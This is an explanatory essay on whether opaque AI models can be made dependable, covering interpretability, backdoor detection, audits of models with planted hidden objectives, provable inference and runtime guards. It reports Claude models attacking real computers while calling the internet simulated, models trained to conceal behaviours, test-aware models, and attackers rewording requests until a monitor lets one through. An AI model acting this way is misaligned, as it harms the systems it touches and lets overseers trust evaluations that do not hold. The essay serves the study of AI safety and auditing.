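Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the steps of a model's calculation. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for doing this with language models, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers wanted to know whether the model first works out that the state is Texas or has memorised a similar sentence.

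Researchers begin by recording activations, the numbers that a model's neurons produce as it processes a sentence. A single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". This gains nothing with three neurons, which have only three pairs, but 1,000 neurons have 499,500 pairs.

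The next step is to separate the activations into features, which are patterns of activity that ideally each stand for one concept. Researchers train a second network to rebuild the activity from a few features at a time, chosen from a very long list. Its training minimises, roughly,

(real activity − rebuilt activity)² + λ × amount of feature activity

The first term makes the rebuilt activity accurate. The second keeps most features switched off, which tends to make the active ones easier to name. The best-known network of this kind is the sparse autoencoder. For Haiku, Anthropic used a related network with 30 million features that imitates what the model's neurons compute. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

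They then trace how the features affect one another. The contribution of one feature to a later one is

activity of the first feature × strength of the connection

Even a short sentence can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the features that matter least. This typically leaves about a tenth of the features and reduces the amount of behaviour explained by about a fifth. For the Dallas sentence, the remaining graph shows "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". It also shows a shortcut that runs alongside these steps.

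The graph describes an imitation of Haiku, so the researchers then intervened in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a LIME score, because the researchers predicted the effect of changing a particular step and then changed it.

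### How much the tracing explains

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Even in those cases, it captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The paper calls its findings existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in a certain context, with no guarantee that it operates elsewhere.

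Much of the gap comes from the imitation, which replaces the model's neurons with features. In a smaller test model, the best set of features gave the same next word piece as the original model on only about half of the test prompts. Error terms that nobody can interpret make up the difference on each prompt. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given. These patterns determine where in the text the model draws information from, so the method can't explain why the model moved information from one word to another.

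If a bank's model approved a fraudulent payment, a tool like this might help investigators find out why, and a one-in-four chance of a good explanation would be useful. But the bank couldn't use the tool to predict what the model will do with the next invoice.

It is also unclear whether the features are the right units. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with known true features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

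A Google DeepMind team tried to settle the matter by asking whether features were useful for a practical task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) wanted to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, one of Google's open models, even when the user disguised them. They compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, which is just a weighted sum of activations:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

Here the a's are activations, and the program learns the weights from requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The researchers trained both methods on some disguises and tested them on others. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one asking for synonyms of words in a dangerous instruction.

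The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new disguises. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 could, but it did worse than the probe on the new disguises, and further training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. The features did help the team notice formatting differences that made the original test too easy, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simpler methods could do that about as well. The DeepMind team decided to lower the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders.

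A probe can serve as an alarm on a language model using little compute, but it is itself a small learned model and does not explain how the large one works. Training a probe also requires labelled examples, which developers can collect for harmful requests but not for a backdoor they have never seen triggered.

### Are the neurons readable after all?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had given up on individual neurons too early. Cammarata had helped establish the view that neurons mix unrelated concepts. A famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V shapes, because it also responds to foxes' faces and pointed flames.

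Other neurons seem to have picked up extra meanings through a chain of associations. One neuron in a language model responded first to "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last might think the neuron combined two unrelated things.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata's preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". About 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata reported similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, but left the details to a later paper.

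The 90% comes from a different model and a different way of judging than the 1.7% figure from 2023 with which some people compared it. A fairer comparison uses the same model, GPT-2 XL, for both figures. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of its neurons in 2023 and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The result depends heavily on what counts as one meaning, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers Cammarata's definition too loose.

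Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence for this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that explanations using neurons need no more parts than explanations using autoencoder features, and they traced circuits directly through the neurons.

If these findings hold up, they remove a weakness of circuit tracing, because researchers could study the model's own parts instead of an imitation that often gives different answers. Researchers would still have to explain what the parts do together. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda objects that a neuron with an innocent meaning could still contribute to something harmful in combination with others.

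### Finding a mechanism and ruling one out

A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose three neurons in a bank's model output 1 when a payment request mentions a boat, a Tuesday and the colour teal, and 0 otherwise. Call these outputs a, b and c. A fourth neuron calculates

h = max(0, a + b + c − 2)

Suppose three neurons in a model each detect a different feature of the text, and a fourth neuron, h, is 1 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise. If the model approves any payment when h is 1, it has a backdoor. Researchers could correctly identify what the first three neurons detect and see nothing wrong with them. The fourth would be 0 on nearly all ordinary text, so looking at the texts that activate it might not help.

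A reviewer who traced the weights could find this backdoor, because the fourth neuron takes its inputs from three neurons with known meanings and strongly affects approvals. This is a good reason to explain every neuron rather than search only for suspicious ones. But nothing in training favours such a tidy arrangement, and a real trigger might be spread over many neurons that also do ordinary work. In a model with a million neurons, leaving 2–4% of the poles unexplained would mean 40,000 to 80,000 unexplained poles, and the backdoor in the example needs only one.

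Sparse autoencoders can also miss the trigger because they learn their features from the text that researchers run through the model. If the trigger never appears in that text, leaving out a feature for it doesn't increase the training loss, so the autoencoder will probably not learn one.

Researchers can show that a mechanism is present with a few well-chosen interventions on one sentence, as Anthropic did in its Dallas example, but to show that a harmful mechanism is absent, they have to account for everything that could affect the output on every input. Even a perfect examination of the weights would not be enough for the networks in Bogdanov and colleagues' proof, because the backdoor consists of knowledge the trainer holds.

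In the 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda asked whether researchers would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be sure they had not missed something. A reader suggested in a comment that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any harmful mechanism hidden there.

This would turn an opaque component into one that people had examined completely, but another commenter replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models they address. The figures for circuit tracing are also discouraging, since a model built from the features alone often predicted a different next word from the original model. Nanda added that the features might carry information that their names don't capture, so people could still miss something in the part they thought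 they understood. Compact proofs have a related problem, because they must assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out.

### Amodei's hopes and Nanda's doubts

Dario Amodei is more hopeful in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), which compares the goal to a medical scan that would reveal a model's tendency to deceive people, its weaknesses to attack and many other problems. Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, and Amodei strongly expected a dependable scan within five to ten years. The essay also acknowledges that much work remained, since Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but even a small model might contain a billion concepts.

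An interpretability method that found most of a model's flaws would be a great help against accidental ones. It would be less useful against planted flaws, because an attacker could study the method and design flaws to evade it.

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive model can easily give the answers people want, but faking its internal activity would be much harder. Nanda still thinks interpretability is useful, but now argues that its tools have deep flaws and that, without a breakthrough, neither internal nor external methods are likely to be highly reliable against systems much more intelligent than people. Nanda tentatively defines high reliability as something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk given that December, describes the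 DeepMind team's move away from trying to understand models completely and towards tasks that it can test on current models.

Nanda recommends combining several imperfect checks. If outside tests miss 10% of dangerous models and an internal check independently misses half, 5% of dangerous models would pass both. This calculation fails against an attacker who looks for a way past both checks, as it does with two proof checkers.

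Nanda makes an exception for a future in which huge numbers of AI researchers might inspect every feature in detail or find methods that nobody has thought of. That future is less remote than it was in 2025, and Cammarata's new count of readable neurons already relied on AI tools. An AI system could describe millions of neurons that no person has time to examine. But people would then have to rely on its descriptions, and a small checking program can't confirm a description of a neuron as it can a formal proof.

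## What can an audit of a learned model find, and what can it miss?

In an audit, people who did not build a model examine it for hidden or unsafe behaviour. Auditors look for particular problems, using whatever access the developer gives them, and rarely try to explain everything the model does. Researchers can measure how well auditors search by planting a flaw in a model and counting how often auditors find it without being told what it is.

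### What auditors do

Suppose the bank hires auditors to examine the language model that summarises its payment requests. They can test its behaviour by sending it thousands of invoices, including some designed to provoke a bad summary. They can search its training data for documents that might have taught it unwanted behaviour, such as favouring one supplier. They can examine its internals with interpretability methods. They can also review how the developer worked, including who could change the training data and what the developer did about warnings from its own tests.

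A review of the training process can reveal things the other methods would probably miss. For example, Anthropic left some exercises out of Claude Mythos 5's training and later thought this was a mistake. A reviewer could find that decision in the company's records and ask about it, but nobody could identify it from the model's weights.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI companies, describes outside assessments largely as a way to confirm the developer's own evaluations and add expertise. Looking for something the developer has missed or hidden is harder and depends heavily on access.

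### What each level of access permits

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

| Access | What auditors get | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to inputs they choose | Run test questions and look for harmful inputs by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Use that information to guide the search |
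| White-box | All weights, activations and gradients, and permission to retrain the model | Calculate harmful inputs, study mechanisms and bring out hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation and internal test results | Trace problems to their source and aim tests better |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, which is mostly what outside auditors of the leading commercial models had received, is too little. Auditors can't try every input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses tend to miss backdoors and adversarial inputs. With gradients, they can calculate which inputs to try, as the attacker did in the stop-sign example.

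Black-box auditors also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If the system has a filter that blocks harmful answers before anyone sees them, the auditors may not be able to tell whether the model rarely produces such answers or the filter is catching them. That matters to a bank that plans to use the same model without the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass the test without fixing the underlying fault.

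Developers worry that giving auditors deeper access to a model could leak its weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis on the developer's machines, set up so that they cannot copy the model, or having them work in a secure room under contract.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) partly counters *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* by defending black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit. Queries provide concrete evidence about the actual system, whatever is inside it, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. That is a good argument when auditors are checking claims about ordinary errors. They can estimate how often the bank's model gets an amount wrong from a random sample of invoices. Such a sample doesn't help much in checking a claim that the model has no backdoor.

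### Four teams and a hidden objective

In March 2025 Anthropic published the results of an auditing game. Its researchers trained a language model to have a hidden objective, then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model.

The objective concerned reward models, which are learned models that grade a language model's answers during training. The researchers wrote documents describing supposed biases in reward models, such as giving higher grades to recipes that include chocolate. They trained the language model on these documents and then trained it to exploit some of the biases. It also began to exploit biases that appeared only in the documents, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of getting high grades from reward models, whatever its users wanted.

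Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used a mixture of behavioural tests, sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it.

This fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but only one team was limited to queries, so some of the difference could be due to skill or luck. The game was also easier than a real audit in one respect, because the training data included documents that described the biases. A flaw that arises naturally usually has no such documents. For example, Mythos 5 dismissed signs that it was attacking real computers, although nobody had written an article telling it to do so.

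### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing on a larger scale. It used 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, four for each of 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a particular country.

Half the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which testers had observed it. Many of the models then readily disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using a more effective method for half of them.

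The auditor, an AI agent called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits when it could only chat with the models. The most useful extra tool, a helper model that wrote many varied texts for the audited model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%.

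Tools that read or changed the model's internals helped less. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any group of models. One tool meant to push the model's internal activity towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3%.

The best tools in AuditBench needed only the model's outputs, which seems to contradict the auditing game. But the AuditBench agent could not search the training data, which was one of the winning teams' methods in the auditing game. The most successful tool also fed the models raw text outside the usual chat format, an option many companies do not offer ordinary customers. Auditors may therefore need special access even for methods that do not examine the model's weights.

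The audits' success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models that had learned the behaviour from documents. The tool helped only modestly on models that had learned it from demonstrations, and this benefit largely disappeared after the more effective training against confessing. Most natural flaws probably come from examples and rewards rather than from descriptions of the flaw, so the models that were harder to audit seem to be the better guide to real audits.

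Auditors also tend to find the kind of problem they look for. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program whose standard scenarios mostly give a model chances to commit serious sabotage. With these summaries, the agent recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17, but a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

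A newer agent would probably do better than Haiku 4.5, which often failed to use evidence its tools had found. Today's best models are much more capable than the ones it audited and might hide a flaw better.

Even a fairly good audit leaves a lot of doubt. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden flaw, and an audit finds 58% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. The chance that a model has a flaw after passing the audit is

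(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 0.045

The audit has cut the risk from 10% to about 4.5%, which is worthwhile but far too little for a component that must almost never fail. The assumption about false alarms is also optimistic. Every AuditBench model had a planted behaviour, and the agent had this information, so the success rates don't measure how often it would wrongly flag a sound model.

### Looking for backdoors in finished models

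A buyer often receives a finished model with little information about how it was trained. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started its TrojAI programme with this situation in mind. The programme began work in 2020. Its organisers planted backdoors, which they called trojans, in many kinds of model and tested whether competing teams could detect them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches.

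Weight analysis checks a model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast, and it works best on small models when the detector's builders can compare similar clean and backdoored models. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's answers. In an image model, it goes roughly like this:

1. Pick one of the labels that the model can give.
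2. Use gradients to search for the smallest patch that makes the model give this label to many different pictures.
3. Do the same for every other label, and look for one that needs an unusually small patch.

If most labels need a patch covering a quarter of the picture, but a small patch is enough to make the model classify every road sign as a speed limit of 80, someone may have trained the model to respond to that small patch. Searching for such patches takes far more computing than weight analysis, but it was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

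Honestly trained models can have similar weaknesses when they learn a false shortcut, like the model that took snow as evidence of a bear. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans, and attackers may be able to exploit them just as they exploit planted ones. A detector that finds one has found a real fault, but the buyer can't conclude from it that the supplier was dishonest.

The detectors probably do better on the planted trojans than they would on a real attacker's. The organisers gave the teams example models to learn from, and a detector can become good at recognising the organisers' habits. Methods that worked on images often failed on text until the teams had done much more work. An attacker can also choose a kind of backdoor that nobody has built a detector for, and some of the provably undetectable backdoors described earlier would evade any efficient detector of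 this sort.

Even when the teams found a backdoor, they could reduce its effect but could not be certain that they had removed it without damaging the model. Reese and colleagues consider large language models the hardest case and call them a security crisis. A trigger in text can be an abstract idea or the direction a conversation has taken, rather than something like a small patch in a picture, so there are too many possibilities to search.

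### When the model suspects a test

Models increasingly consider that they may be under test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of cases in one alignment evaluation.

A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would otherwise. But if auditors can't rule out a difference, the tests provide much less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose a model passes 1,000 random tests but suspects a test in 960 of them. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 passes would support a claim that it misbehaves in less than 0.3% of cases. If the auditors count only the 40 cases in which it suspected nothing, they can claim only that it misbehaves in less than 7.5%. Even those 40 may be unrepresentative, since something about them made the test harder to recognise.

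A model that treats an audit as an exercise can also look worse than it is, because it might take risks that it would avoid in real use. Some of the Claude models that broke into outside systems in 2026 had described the internet as simulated. Auditors therefore can't assume that real behaviour will be worse than test behaviour and just add a safety margin.

Evaluators disagree about how serious this is now. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warning that people are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that there is now strong evidence that current systems do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. Mallen also said it is very difficult to make test results informative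 about untested settings.

### Proving which model replied

An audit is useful to the bank only if the model the auditors examined is the one that reads its invoices. A service might secretly switch to a cheaper model, or an intruder might alter the replies, and the answers could still look perfectly competent. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that lets customers check this without seeing the weights. It works as follows:

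1. The provider calculates a commitment, a kind of mathematical fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them, and publishes it.
2. When the model answers a request, the provider can also produce a proof that the committed weights generated that answer.
3. The customer's computer checks the proof against the commitment.

If auditors publish the commitment of the model they examined, customers can check that they are getting the same one.

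Anthropic and its collaborators tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, preparing the commitment takes about 39 minutes and is done once per model. On one high-end graphics chip, the prover handles about 110 word pieces a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 word pieces is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds.

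Producing the proofs took about 72 times as much work per chip as running the model normally, and about 94 times under the heaviest load. But customers may not need a proof of every reply. If a provider had to prove one reply in 1,000, which the customer picked at random afterwards, the extra computing would be about 7%. A provider that used a cheaper model for a tenth of its replies would have about a 0.5% chance of getting through 50 such checks (0.9⁵⁰). Random checks would be much less likely to catch someone who altered a single important reply, so the bank would want a proof for each of its largest payments.

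Rounding also creates a practical obstacle. FlashProve uses a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while providers normally use rounded decimals. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies produced in the normal way matched the whole-number version's first choice at every position. A provider would have to run the whole-number version for its customers or accept a looser check with a weaker guarantee.

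The developers used Lean to prove that the protocol is sound and hides the weights. Their proofs also cover a slow checking program they wrote in Lean. The fast C++ program meant for everyday use gave the same results on every test, but the proofs don't cover it. Anthropic does not promise that its paper, its Lean version and its running code all describe the same system, so people still have to compare them.

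FlashProve makes a good audit more useful by tying its result to particular weights, but it doesn't show that a reply is safe. If the audit missed a backdoor in the committed model, FlashProve will still correctly prove that this model produced the reply.

### Who lets the auditors in

Auditors usually depend on the companies they examine. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one researcher says that companies give access to unreleased models voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies. The researcher blames this for short testing periods and limited access.

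Audits can be short. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five working days to evaluate a model called Astra before its release. SecureBio got four and had to reduce the scope of its work. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days.

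Companies have since offered closer access. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like an employee's. On September 18 more than 100 experts, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets out five conditions for arrangements of this kind:

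- Evaluators should be independent, keep editorial control and have no other significant business with the company.
- Companies should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them disclose their disagreements.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods and findings, after only limited and temporary redactions, and speak directly to the company's board.
- They should have protection from retaliation, including funding that continues if their findings are unwelcome.
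- They should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

Accenture appears not to meet the condition about other business, because NPR reports that it also helps Anthropic promote its AI tools to businesses. The access condition would give evaluators much of what Casper and colleagues asked for, and would also let them question staff in private.

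Some critics doubt that the evaluators behind the letter are independent enough. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the forum's twelve member organisations have close ties to the AI industry through their donors and staff. For example, one member's chief executive used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. A follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), objects that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The check also can't remove the worry that an evaluator won't be invited back after an unfavourable report. According to NPR, METR, a prominent evaluator, has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it a reason to stay on friendly terms with those companies.

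These ties don't show that any particular finding is wrong, but other industries offer reasons for concern. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recalls that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and looked away when signs of fraud appeared. The paper prefers the example of Germany's TÜV inspectors. Their history began after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, when more than 20 business owners set up an association that both inspected and insured boilers. Because the association had to pay for explosions, its inspectors had a good reason to report cracks. Auditors of a language model, unlike boiler inspectors, who knew what a dangerous crack looked like, often have to work out what they are looking for.

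## Can a system be dependable when one of its components is not understood?

If an audit cuts the chance of a hidden flaw to 4.5%, about one model in 22 that passes still has one. Designers can therefore plan for the model to fail and limit the damage. An electrician, for example, can be confident that a household fuse will cut the current without knowing why a toaster might short-circuit.

### Safe AI and safe use of AI

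*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes a tension between assuring the model itself ("safe AI", as in the trustworthiness perspective) and assuring the system around it ("safe use of AI", as in the dependability perspective).

In their longer report, Bloomfield and Rushby list three strategies for any critical system: avoid faults, tolerate them, or limit the damage and recover. Avoiding faults to the standard required of an airliner takes near-complete understanding, which nobody has of a large learned model. Recovery works for harms that people can undo, but not when the first failure is catastrophic. That leaves tolerating faults as the main strategy, which works only if someone can state what counts as a dangerous output.

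The best argument for the dependability perspective is that it can produce a safety case that barely mentions the model. A company that replaces its model every few months would have to redo most of its analysis of the model's training and internals each time, but an argument about a safeguard outside the model, such as a fuse, would stay valid.

The case for working on the model is stronger than Bloomfield and Rushby's preference suggests. A guard can enforce only a rule that someone has written in terms the guard can measure, and they acknowledge that for general office work it is hard to specify a correct answer. If a guard has to step in constantly, people find it a nuisance and switch it off. However good the guard is, halving the model's failure rate roughly halves the number of failures that get past it.

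In practice most designers need some of both. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest deciding explicitly how much the safety case should depend on the model itself being reliable, anywhere from not at all to entirely. They complain that researchers working on trustworthy models often skip this step and never consider how much confidence the possible harms require.

### A simple controller in reserve

In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which let engineers try out new control software on a running machine without relying on it to keep the machine safe. Simplex combines an advanced controller that performs well but nobody fully trusts, a simple controller that engineers have analysed thoroughly, and a small program that switches between them. The engineers first work out the recovery region, the set of situations from which the simple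 controller can always keep the machine safe. The switching program lets the advanced controller act only while the machine is certain to stay inside that region.

Take a warehouse truck that is heading for a wall at 4 metres per second under a learned controller. The simple controller does nothing but brake, at 2 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

speed² / (2 × braking) = 16 / 4 = 4 metres

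The deciding program runs every tenth of a second. It can't wait until the wall is 4 metres away, because the learned controller might accelerate before the next run. If the motor can add at most 1 metre per second squared, the truck could cover another 0.405 metres and reach 4.1 metres per second. It would then need 4.2 metres to stop, so the program has to switch to the brakes if the wall is closer than about 4.61 metres. On a wet floor where the brakes manage only 1.5 metres per second squared, that distance rises to about 6 metres.

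This calculation does not depend on how the learned controller works. The truck would still stop if the controller's weights were random or an attacker had chosen them. The argument does depend on four conditions, each of which engineers know how to check: the brakes must perform as stated, the distance sensor must be right, the deciding program must run on time, and the learned controller must be unable to interfere with any of them.

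Aviation engineers call this approach runtime assurance. Sha pointed to the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller written for that aircraft and a second one based on the older control laws of the 747. The F-16 fighter has had an automatic ground-avoidance system since 2014. It continually compares a map of the terrain with the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard. Just before it would be too late for that manoeuvre to clear the ground, the system flies it and then returns control to the pilot. It has saved at least a dozen pilots, some of whom had blacked out. The pilot is the opaque component here. The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not impede the pilot" above avoiding a crash, since pilots would have turned off a system that interfered with their flying.

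The design depends on having a safe state to fall back on. A truck can stop, and a bank can hold a payment until the morning. But a backup controller can't retrieve a password that an assistant has already emailed to a stranger, so any check has to happen before the email is sent.

### Outputs that ordinary software can check

Some outputs are hard to produce but easy to check, even when nobody understands how they were produced. A learned model might plan a delivery route that no simple program could have found, but a simple program can confirm that every road exists, that the lorry fits under every bridge and that the driver gets a break.

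Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, tried this on a wing spar, the beam that runs along the inside of an aircraft's wing. An AI system wrote a program that generates the spar's shape. The shape had to pass 23 automatic checks before analysis, and it passed them all on the first attempt. Established engineering software then calculated the stresses, with no AI involved.

The calculated stresses were comfortably low, but Tan did not count that as a pass. The software divides a part into small pieces, and engineers trust its answer only if the answer hardly changes when the pieces get smaller. For some of the stress limits that evidence was too weak, so those limits went to an engineer for judgement. Tan had set this rule in advance, which is the useful part of the example. But this was a single case run by the framework's own author, so it is weak evidence of how often AI-written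 designs would pass.

Like machine-checked proofs, these checks can miss whatever the rules leave out, as Tan acknowledges. If no rule reserves space for a fuel pipe, a spar can pass every check and still not fit in the wing.

People can sometimes check a model's answer without knowing the right one. Bloomfield and Rushby mention running several copies of a model on slightly different inputs to look for bias. A bank could submit a loan application to its model twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and investigate any difference between the decisions.

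In the bank's payment summaries, ordinary software can check the amount and account number against the payment record. Better still, it can print them straight from the record, so that the model never handles them. But no ordinary program can check the model's statement that a payment looks routine.

### The arithmetic of a guard

When a guard watches a component, harm requires both to fail on the same demand:

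chance of harm = chance the component fails × share of those failures the guard misses

Suppose the component fails once in 1,000 demands. Engineers test the guard by pairing randomly chosen demands with deliberately bad outputs, and it misses one in 10,000. If the two kinds of failure have nothing to do with each other, the chance of harm is

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

At those rates, over 10 million demands, the component fails on 10,000 and the guard would miss a bad output on 1,000. If these cases are scattered at random, they should coincide about once. But if both tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, such as fog or bad handwriting, all 1,000 could fall among the component's 10,000 failures. The guard would then miss a tenth of those failures, and the chance of harm per demand would be 1/1,000 × 1/10, or one in 10,000. That is a thousand times higher than in the random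 case, although both original measurements were correct.

Testing can settle which figure is right only with a very large number of demands. By the 3/n rule, showing that the guard misses fewer than one in 10,000 of the component's real failures requires 30,000 of those failures without a miss, and the component takes 30 million demands to produce that many. Showing that the whole system fails less than once in ten million demands also takes 30 million demands. Multiplying the two rates therefore saves no testing unless there is some other reason to believe that the guard's failures are unrelated to the component's.

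In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs developed separately fail independently. Students at two universities, working independently, wrote 27 programs from a single specification for a simplified anti-missile system. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if their failures were unrelated, and on two inputs eight programs failed. Some cases were harder than others, and different students made mistakes on the same ones.

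Language models have more in common than those students did, because they learn from much of the same text. Tan cites two studies from 2025. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found substantially correlated errors, especially among the larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities increase. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, have little doubt that combining different components usually helps, but say it is hard to show how much it helps in a particular case.

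There is a sounder calculation for guards that are simple enough to contain no faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby published it in 2012:

chance of harm ≤ chance the component fails × chance the guard has any fault

If engineers who have examined the guard are 99% confident that it has no fault, the chance of harm is at most 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000. This assumes the worst case, in which a faulty guard misses everything. It doesn't assume that the guard's mistakes are unrelated to the component's, because a guard without faults makes no mistakes. This estimate of the risk is 100 times higher than one in ten million, but it is better supported.

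The difference grows when someone is attacking the system. An attacker who can make the component fail at will raises its probability of failure from one in 1,000 to one. The chance of harm is then at most 1%, which is the chance that the simple guard has a fault. If the guard is instead a learned model, the attacker can search for an input that defeats both the component and the guard, for example by following the gradient of their summed errors.

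*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) warns that a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests can still be exploited through the other 1%. If each new wording has a 1% chance of getting through, 300 attempts give a 95% chance that at least one does (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), and a competent attacker would learn from the refusals. Similarly, a forbidden output can get through by accident when a system has a model retry after each failed check until an output passes.

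### When the guard has to perceive the world

The warehouse truck needed only a distance, but a self-driving car needs information about its surroundings, which it gets from learned models that interpret cameras and other sensors. Engineers can build a conventional guard that simulates each planned manoeuvre and rejects the unsafe ones, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the guard relies on the same learned models for its information about the road. If the models fail to detect a pedestrian, the guard will approve a manoeuvre that hits that person.

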